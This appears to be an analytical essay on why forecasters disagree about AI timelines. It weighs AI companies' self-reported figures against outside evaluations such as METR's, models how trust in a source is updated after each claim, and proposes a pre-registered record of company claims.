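| Lifland and colleagues | Replace human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | Replace human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Work as an automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |

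Some of these forecasts differ because they are about different things. AI might take over AI research well before it could do every office job. But definitions don't explain most of the largest gap in the table. Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard for white-collar AI than the Institute does, requiring it to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, and still expect it about two decades sooner. The Institute's limit on cost and its requirement that most of the panel agree could account for a few of those years.

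### Whether forecasters have moved apart

If company announcements polarized forecasters, optimists and pessimists should have moved in opposite directions as the announcements accumulated. Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute provide some evidence on this. It asked the same experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used Nate Silver's scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose in every group, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, while the gap between experts and the public widened.

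Averages can hide polarization among individuals. 11% of participants lowered their forecasts by more than a point, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point. Some of the 11% may have reacted against companies' claims, but others may have expected faster progress or just answered differently the second time.

The Institute's published highlights don't include a question about trust in AI companies. The nearest question is whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive. About 70% of superforecasters said yes, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The groups fall in the same order when they predict how soon AI will manage eight-hour software tasks, with superforecasters giving the earliest date. But three groups would match in order by chance one time in six, and a person can expect good things from AI while distrusting the companies that make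 it. A better test would be to ask each forecaster about both trust and timelines, then check whether the answers are correlated within each group.

### How forecasters use company figures

The AI Futures Project uses company figures but discounts them. In August it forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers. It assumes that the gain, which is this multiple minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

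months remaining = doubling time × log₂(gain needed/gain now)

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times faster in August, that the milestone required 20 times, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months. The number of doublings left is log₂(19/1), so the milestone was 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, away. Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at 4 times in April. If Kokotajlo had accepted that figure, he would have got 13 months. He mentions 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR experiment, which would give 44 months. So how much someone trusts the reported speed-up can move the date by more than two and a half years.

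Trust matters less to the doubling time. The staff's estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees always report three times the true gain, the true gain also rose twelvefold. The AI Futures Project makes this argument and adds that it fails if the exaggeration has been growing. The two surveys also weren't quite comparable, since the first figure is a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

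METR's November report changed the group's forecasts more than any other evidence. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, while thezvi's forecast hardly moved. He already believed the companies' accounts of their own progress, and wondered why others needed "three people from METR" to tell them the same thing. This is the clearest case of trust affecting timelines. After an outside group confirmed much of what Anthropic had said, forecasters who had discounted the company's claims moved closer to the forecast of one who hadn't. Trust may not explain all of the change, because the report also contained scores for unreleased models that were new to everyone outside Anthropic.

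Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the redacted evidence, used the staff's claims only as a cross-check. She reasoned that doubling the overall pace of progress would require software to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast, because computing power also contributes to progress. If software improvements depend equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, and that computing doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. She raised this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff put the speedup at 12 times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but they aren't fully independent, because METR's doubling rests on scores that Anthropic supplied.

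Some skeptics rely on company figures themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his case for slower progress on data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He calls METR's staff honest and competent, and criticizes Anthropic for redacting too much. Gary Marcus's objection to METR's graph likewise concerned which tasks it covered and how often a model has to succeed.

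Naam, the skeptic, relies on OpenAI's self-reported results, while an outside evaluator had the most influence on the group with the shortest timelines. If long timelines came from distrusting companies, we would expect nearly the reverse. Naam's trust is reasonable, since OpenAI had little to gain by making its agents look worse than they are.

Someone like Dario Amodei can see Anthropic's data for himself, so his forecasts hardly depend on trust. In September he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He has since published a second essay with legislative proposals, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Forecasters who can't see that data have to decide how much weight to give people in his position.

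### Whether insiders know better

The best argument for deferring to insiders is that they see the evidence first. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't released by the time of METR's report, according to The Indian Express. So even a careful forecaster who relied on public models would have been months behind.

However, people with access to the data can still disagree about what it means. NDTV reports that there was some disagreement within METR's team. METR says that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations," and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too. Insiders also have no special knowledge of how quickly the rest of the economy can change. According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that real-world inertia would delay complete social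 change.

The best argument for skepticism is that AI companies attract people who already expect AI to advance quickly. Suppose 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and they are five times as likely as other researchers to join an AI company. They will make up 56% of the companies' research staff even if nobody there has seen any special evidence. Companies also often pay employees partly in shares, which are worth more if investors are optimistic too. In early results from the Institute's panel project, industry leaders were far more optimistic than other experts, but this doesn't help decide between the two arguments, because we would expect it if either were right.

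Selection and pay can explain why insiders' estimates are high, but they don't easily explain a sudden rise. The speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported tripled between the spring and October, and the company is unlikely to have replaced its cautious employees with enthusiasts in that time. The motive to exaggerate may have grown as the share offering approached, since Anthropic had already published earlier staff survey results and employees could have expected investors to see their answers. But Cotra reached a similar figure without starting from those answers, so exaggeration probably isn't the whole explanation.

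It therefore seems sensible to defer to insiders about what their unreleased models can do, but to defer much less to them about when those models will transform other people's work.

### Forecasts without self-reported figures

A simple way to test how much trust matters is to leave out everything companies report about themselves. This removes the staff surveys, the shares of work AI does and the scores of unreleased models. The main remaining evidence is METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR still needs companies to give it early access to some models, but it runs the tests itself.

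The trend is still steep. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Single results vary a lot, but Epoch's index shows a similar trend. It has been rising by about 15 points a year, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, which implies a doubling every four months.

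Forecasters who distrust AI companies' self-reported results have much weaker evidence that progress has recently sped up, but nearly the same evidence for the longer trend. METR's central estimate of 1.9 depends on Anthropic's internal scores, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that the figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

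The AI Futures Project's forecasts show what the acceleration is worth in years. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Both now expect one in 2027, so most of the evidence that depends on Anthropic's data moved them by roughly one to three years. Their earlier forecasts also used staff surveys, but those mattered less than they might seem to. In August the AI Futures Project compared three methods, based on METR's time horizons, the speed-up of programmers and company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. (The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Lifland had seen some results before he chose his estimates.)

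Someone who rejected all of Anthropic's figures might go back to expecting a superhuman researcher in about 2030. The forecast from the Institute's experts would still be about 20 years later. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ and the experts answered six months before METR's report. Even so, distrust of companies seems to explain only a few years of the disagreement.

### From test scores to paid work

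Views about how test performance carries over to real jobs probably explain much more of the disagreement than trust does. The Institute's superforecasters expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028 but didn't expect AGI until 2047. The experts gave 2030 and 2050. Both groups expected about two decades between a strong result on METR's test and AI that can do every office job. METR runs that test itself, so distrust of companies can't account for that gap. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development so much that the remaining abilities follow within a year or two.

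The experts also seem to have expected the measured trend to slow sharply. They predicted a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but their median date for eight hours, only about 1.2 doublings more, was 2030. Medians from separate questions aren't always consistent, so this comparison may exaggerate the slowdown they expected. Mythos Preview had nearly reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed.

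Naam's data partly support the doubt that test scores carry over to real work. But part of the gap he found comes from how people measure task length. METR times programmers with general skills, while a company's own engineers already know the code and may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about 3 times. Engineers may also give a better model harder tasks, which would hide some of its improvement.

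Suppose Clara and David both trust OpenAI's data and want to know when AI will do a month of engineering work (about 167 hours) with 80% success. Clara starts from the benchmark-based figure for OpenAI, which is 33 times 16 minutes, or 8.8 hours. If that doubles every four months, she would expect it to take 17 months. David starts from the 16 minutes that Naam calculated, so at the same rate of growth he would expect it to take 37 months. If he also thinks that performance on real work doubles only every eight months, he would expect it to take more than six years.

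The different starting points separate them by less than two years, and the slower growth adds another three. The rate of improvement on real work therefore matters most. Naam says OpenAI's figures from June to October show that rate well below what benchmark trends predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate, but further similar releases could.

People who accept that AI progress has recently accelerated also disagree about why. METR thinks AI is causing most of the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Progress should slow when spending does if the economists are right, but it could keep getting faster if METR is.

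### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an earlier attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find out why people disagree so much about AI, although that project was about the risk of catastrophe rather than timelines. The Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament had found that specialists were much more worried than generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people from the two camps for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate the source of their disagreement.

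The concerned group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants spent many hours reading new material and arguing with each other. They also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most.

Neither group moved much toward the other. Even one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), which summarizes a Vox article about the study, says the two groups differed mainly about the long-term future of AI and who has the burden of proof. Two people can accept the same published scores and disagree about how alarming they are if one thinks a prediction of unprecedented change needs overwhelming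 evidence and the other thinks the burden falls on those who expect normal life to continue.

The study was small, and its groups disagreed from the start, so it can't show how common such disagreements are. It also took place before companies published most of the internal figures that forecasters now argue about. But both groups saw the same material and heard each other's arguments at length, and trust in AI companies wasn't among the main disagreements in that summary.

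## Whether a track record should settle who is trustworthy

Trust may explain only a few years of forecasters' disagreement about timelines, but that part looks easiest to settle. Companies have made many claims, outsiders have checked some of them, and Clara and David could count how many held up. This would bring them closer together if they had a fair list of claims. Without one, people tend to judge a company by whether its claims match what they already believe, and each new claim can then make them disagree more about how far to trust it.

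### How a claim changes trust in the company that makes it

A claim can change a listener's trust in the company as well as her forecast, and Henderson and Gebharter work out how. In their model, a reliable company makes a claim only if it is true. A listener who gives the claim a prior probability h therefore expects a reliable company to make it with probability h and an unreliable one to make it with probability a. This gives

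likelihood ratio for the company being reliable = h/a

So the claim raises her trust only if she already thought it more likely than a.

Suppose Clara gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and David gives it 20%. Both have 50% trust in the company, and both think an unreliable company would make the claim half the time. If the company then makes the claim, Clara's trust rises to 58% and David's falls to 29%, even though neither has found out whether the claim is true. Both also become more confident in the claim, Clara to 88% and David to 43%.

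Their next disagreement will be larger as a result. Henderson and Gebharter don't cover several reports from one source, but the calculation is easy to extend if the claims are unrelated. Suppose the company makes a second claim, to which Clara and David both give a 30% chance. With their original trust, both would have risen to 56%. Now Clara rises to 62% and David only to 44%.

If a is high, a bold claim lowers almost everyone's trust in the company. In the engineering example, where a was 0.9, the announcement raised Clara's belief from 30% to 70%. But it was three times as likely to come from an unreliable company as from a reliable one, so her trust should have dropped from 80% to 57%, and David's from 10% to 4%. An admission of failure would have been (1 − h)/(1 − a), or 7, times as likely to come from a reliable company as from an unreliable one, so it would have raised Clara's trust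 to 97% and David's to 44%. A company that understands this might admit to a few harmless failures to gain trust.

### Counting the claims that hold up

People can avoid this problem by waiting to see which claims come true. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call this an outcome-based strategy in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*. Their example is a pregnancy test, whose accuracy anyone can estimate by comparing its results with who turns out to be pregnant.

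The usual mathematics for this starts with a Beta distribution. Beta(8,2) describes someone who expects 80% of a company's claims to hold up, and who holds that opinion about as firmly as if she had already seen eight succeed and two fail. If she then sees s of n claims hold up,

new estimate = (8 + s)/(10 + n)

Let Clara start with Beta(8,2) and David with Beta(2,8). The table also shows a more stubborn David, who starts at the same 20% but holds his opinion ten times as firmly:

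| | Before | After 14 of 20 claims hold up | After 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, Beta(8,2) | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| David, Beta(2,8) | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| Stubborn David, Beta(20,80) | 20% | 28% | 45% |

Clara and the ordinary David move toward each other over 20 claims, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 20. The stubborn David is still 45 points below Clara after the same claims, so how quickly a track record settles a disagreement depends on how firmly people held their initial opinions.

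These percentages estimate how often the company's claims are true, which depends partly on how ambitious the claims are, so they aren't quite trust in Bovens and Hartmann's sense. Suppose 70% of a company's claims hold up. If outsiders had given them a 30% chance on average, the announcements had a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. If outsiders had already given them a 70% chance, the ratio was 1 and the announcements gave them no new information. A company could therefore build an excellent record by claiming only what everyone expects.

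The method also needs outcomes that people can observe repeatedly. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, point out that many questions are about single events, such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy. The arrival of AGI is also a single event. A company that says AGI is two years away may have a long record on benchmark scores, but it has no record of correctly predicting AGI.

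### Judging a company by what it says

When people can't check outcomes, they often judge a person by the content of their claims. If a stranger says the Earth is flat, most listeners will trust the stranger less. This belief-based judgment is sensible up to a point, since reliable people say fewer implausible things.

Collins and colleagues found that people judge a speaker's reliability by whether what the speaker says fits their expectations, even when they have only one claim to judge by. In one experiment, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, then rated it again after reading a claim the speaker had made. An expected claim, such as that plenty of fluids help a severe cough, raised the rating by an average of 0.45 points. An unexpected claim, such as that valium helps a severe cough, lowered it by an average of 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with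 79 people recruited online, expected claims had a similar effect, but the drop after unexpected claims was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

A third experiment, with 416 people, didn't mention reliability. Participants read that a speaker had told someone something either expected or unexpected, then rated an unrelated claim by the same speaker. They rated the second claim 0.64 points more convincing if the first had been expected. Nobody had told them that the unexpected claims were false, and people in the earlier experiments hadn't ruled such claims out, rating them about 3 or 4 out of 10 on average. So a forecaster who finds a company's first announcement far-fetched will probably be harder to convince with the next one, even if no one has checked either.

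Olsson's model, in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong, shows how far this can go. Suppose David gives a claim a 5% chance. He thinks the company is right about two-thirds of the time but isn't sure of that (his opinion is Beta(2,1)). The company then makes the same claim three times, and after each time he revises both his belief and his trust:

| | Belief in the claim | Expected accuracy of the company |
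|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 67% |
| After the first statement | 9.5% | 52% |
| After the second | 10.4% | 43% |
| After the third | 8.1% | 37% |

By the third statement, David has come to think the company is wrong more often than right, although he has not caught it in an error. He therefore treats the company's repetition of the claim as evidence that the claim is false.

This reversal depends on a shortcut. David updates his belief and his trust separately after each statement and forgets how the two are connected. If he considered all three statements together, on the same assumptions, he would end at 17%. Von Sydow and colleagues call listeners in this model "naive" Bayesians for this kind of reason. Real people probably take shortcuts too, so the model may still describe their behavior fairly well, but it doesn't show that a perfect reasoner would reach David's conclusion.

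### What belief-based judgment does to a community

In the simulations by Hahn and colleagues, groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents start with no opinion about a claim. Each agent occasionally receives a piece of evidence, which points the right way 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, depending on the run. Agents who become fairly sure may share their opinion with their neighbors. Some groups always assume that a source is right 66% of the time, while others start from that figure and revise it according to how well each report fits their beliefs. Every agent also has a "shadow" that sees the same evidence but never talks to anyone.

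The researchers called a group polarized if, after 50 rounds, at least one agent was over 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was as sure it was false. Shadows with fixed trust never polarized, but some groups of shadows that revised their trust did. Talking to others had a larger effect, and it polarized agents with fixed trust too. Polarization was greatest among agents who both talked to others and revised their trust, and it increased further as their network grew.

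Revising trust didn't make up for this with better accuracy. The two strategies were about equally accurate overall, and agents who assumed everyone was moderately reliable did surprisingly well. *How Good is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2018) also compared outcome-based and belief-based strategies, and found some conditions in which no strategy helps.

Although these agents aim only to be accurate, their behavior can look like motivated reasoning, because an agent who has come to distrust a source may treat its evidence as support for the opposite view. *A Bayesian Network Model of Political Belief Polarisation*, a Cambridge thesis, proposes a similar loop in politics. In its model, people decide that sources they disagree with are biased and discount what those sources say later. This moves them closer to their allies and makes the opposing sources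 seem even more biased.

Forecasters could easily fall into the same loop. Someone who expects slow progress will find most company announcements implausible and trust the companies less after each one, while someone who expects fast progress will hear the same announcements and think the companies are being straightforward. After a few years, both could sincerely say that they based their level of trust on experience.

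### A provisional record of AI claims

A list of outcomes should help, and the cases so far are a start. It should also include two benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and later withdrew. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes what happened.

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a more reliable measure of programming ability. The benchmark gives a model real bug reports and change requests from open-source projects and runs each project's own tests on the model's solution. In February 2026 OpenAI said people should no longer use it to judge the strongest models. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details the task never mentioned, such as a specific function name, or behavior it never asked for. The tasks had also been public for so long that models might have seen the answers in training.

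OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI had five engineers review each task it had flagged as suspicious. It found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

Withdrawing a benchmark doesn't show that the scores on it were inflated. Leaked answers make a score too high, but tests that reject correct solutions make it too low, and readers can't easily tell which effect was larger. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish the verdicts on individual tasks that would have let others recalculate old scores.

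In the table below, "upheld" means that outsiders confirmed the claim, and "inflated" means that the claim gave too favorable an impression, even if the figure was real.

| Claim | Made by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified is a reliable measure of coding ability | OpenAI, August 2024 | Withdrawn |
| o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath | OpenAI, December 2024 | Unresolved |
| Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena | Meta, April 2025 | Inflated |
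| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | OpenAI vice president, October 2025 | Withdrawn |
| SWE-Bench Pro is a good replacement for Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | Withdrawn |
| Mythos Preview can carry out long cyberattacks | Anthropic, April 2026 | Upheld for weakly defended networks |
| Mythos Preview is far better than older models at finding unknown flaws | Anthropic, April 2026 | Unresolved |
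| AI has less than doubled the pace of Anthropic's research | Anthropic, August 2026 | Understated the speed-up, according to METR |
| GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Upheld |
| Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 92 points on that test | OpenAI, September 2026 | Inflated |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI, September 2026 | Unresolved |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic, September 2026 | Unresolved |
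| Navier–Stokes solutions can break down under an outside force | OpenAI, September 2026 | Upheld |
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI, October 2026 | Upheld by OpenAI's committee; critics dispute the definition |

Four of the ten settled claims held up as stated. If Clara and David updated their Beta distributions on that record, she would drop from 80% to 60% and he would rise from 20% to 30%. But they could easily argue for other totals. The two SWE-bench entries are recommendations, and leaving them out makes the count four of eight. The ARC-AGI-3 result appears twice, once as a score and once as a comparison. The total also depends on whose statements count as the company's. The table includes a vice president's post on X but leaves out Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

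More importantly, the list isn't a fair sample, because it consists mostly of disputed claims. Suppose a company makes 200 claims and 180 of them are true. If outsiders dispute 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, they will dispute 16 false claims and 9 true ones. Someone who knew only about the disputed claims would conclude that the company is right 36% of the time, when the real figure is 90%. The list leaves out routine benchmark scores that outsiders repeated without problems, like those Epoch AI checked on GPQA Diamond.

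Some biases work in the other direction. A false claim that nobody can check doesn't cause a scandal, and spectacular successes such as the Navier–Stokes proof attract as much attention as failures do. So readers can't use the table to estimate how often AI companies are right. It is more useful for showing which kinds of claims remain unresolved. Two of the four are about what AI does inside a company, and a third is about a version of o3 that OpenAI never released.

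### Why a good record may not carry over

Even a complete record covers only the past, and a company's reliability can change. The people who wrote its last launch post may have left, and a company about to sell shares has new reasons to impress investors. The calculation for Clara and David and the pregnancy-test example both assume that reliability stays the same. Forecasters can allow for change simply by giving older claims less weight. If Clara and David counted each of the 20 claims as half a claim, they would end at 75% and 45%, a gap of 30 points instead of 20.

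A record in one area may also be a poor guide to another. In the third experiment by Collins and colleagues, one speaker was a sports reporter who had correctly predicted the winner of the last ten races he covered and then predicted the result of a yacht race. A listener might give him some credit for general good judgment, but it would be a mistake to treat those ten races as a record on yachts. Similarly, a company can be scrupulous about public benchmarks and careless about internal figures. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for the previous model, without describing the test's contents or how anyone had vetted it. OpenAI's accuracy in reporting public test results is only weak evidence that this comparison is sound.

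A dishonest company could also earn trust by being truthful about small claims, then use that trust to get away with a large lie. In economists' models of reputation, a dishonest player often tells the truth while little is at stake, because a good name is worth more than a small gain. Suppose getting caught in a lie would cost a company $1 billion in lost business. Padding a benchmark score might bring in $20 million, but with an 80% chance of exposure the expected cost is $800 million, so the company reports the score honestly. Overstating its internal progress before a share sale might bring in $2 billion with a 10% chance of exposure, so the company lies because the gain far exceeds the expected cost of $100 million.

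A company that lies only when it benefits, and has nothing to gain by lying about benchmark scores, would have the same record on those scores as an honest company. The likelihood ratio would be 1 whether there were 20 accurate scores or 200, so the scores wouldn't help anyone tell the two companies apart. Only claims where a lie would have benefited the company can do that. OpenAI's disclosure of how often its agents needed human help is therefore stronger evidence of honesty than another accurate benchmark score.

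### What a usable record would need

A fair record has to start before anyone knows the results. Drug companies now register trials in advance, and AI companies could do the same for any test they might later want to quote. They would list the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and the score that would count as success. Outsiders could add their own estimates of how likely that score is, which would later show whether the company had claimed anything surprising.

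Companies would object that this reveals their plans. They could file sealed entries instead, using the kind of cryptographic hash that Anthropic published for the flaws Mythos found. Everyone would see how many entries a company had filed and how many it never opened. Outsiders still wouldn't know why a result was missing, but that would be much better than not knowing that a test had taken place. Enforcement is the harder problem, because leaderboards, large customers or the press would have to ignore unregistered results, as medical journals did with unregistered trials.

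Clara and David would also have to agree on who decides whether a claim held up. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that anyone who counts outcomes assumes the final observation can be trusted completely, and that one can always ask what justifies this trust. With AI, the final observation is usually another organization's report. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 50% chance, has 50% trust in the company, and assumes that an unreliable source would confirm the claim half the time. The company then makes the claim and an auditor rejects it. Henderson and Gebharter's equations lower her trust in the company to 17% if she has 80% trust in the auditor, but only to 44% if she has 20% trust in the auditor.

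An audit can't settle much between people who disagree about whether to trust the auditor. It would help if, before seeing any findings, forecasters named the auditors they would accept, because afterwards they will be tempted to judge the auditor by the findings. They might need different auditors for different claims. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is valid, but checking a company's internal figures requires someone with access to its records.

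A count of right and wrong results also leaves out the size of each error. Suppose one company overstates ten scores by 1 point each, while another gets nine exactly right and overstates the tenth by 30. The count gives the first company 0 out of 10 and the second 9 out of 10. But the first is off by an average of 1 point and the second by 3, and readers can correct the first company's scores by subtracting a point from each. The record should therefore give the average error and its direction.

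Predictions need probabilities before anyone can score them this way. OpenAI gave no probability for its March 2028 goal of an automated AI researcher, so the goal can't count for or against the company's judgment. If OpenAI had given it a 70% chance, forecasters could at least group it with other 70% predictions and see whether about 70% of them came true.

Ganhotra proposes something narrower, which he sums up as "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Anyone who publishes a benchmark score would also have to publish how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what they did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a score for that part. He wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks.

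The second score could matter a lot. Ganhotra cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older programming benchmarks, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Familiar problems may also be easier, so leaked answers may not explain the whole gap. Companies already have some of this information. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score to note that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Three months later, it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Ganhotra complains that the labs footnote such scores and keep reporting them.

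An audit trail would help readers interpret the scores a company publishes, but it wouldn't reveal the scores the company chose to leave out, so it can't replace a register.

A register would also take time to work. Starting from their original opinions, Clara and David would need to see about 110 scored claims before their estimates came within 5 points of each other, which would take more than four years at 25 claims a year. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher well before then, so if they are right, the record would come too late to settle the argument about it.
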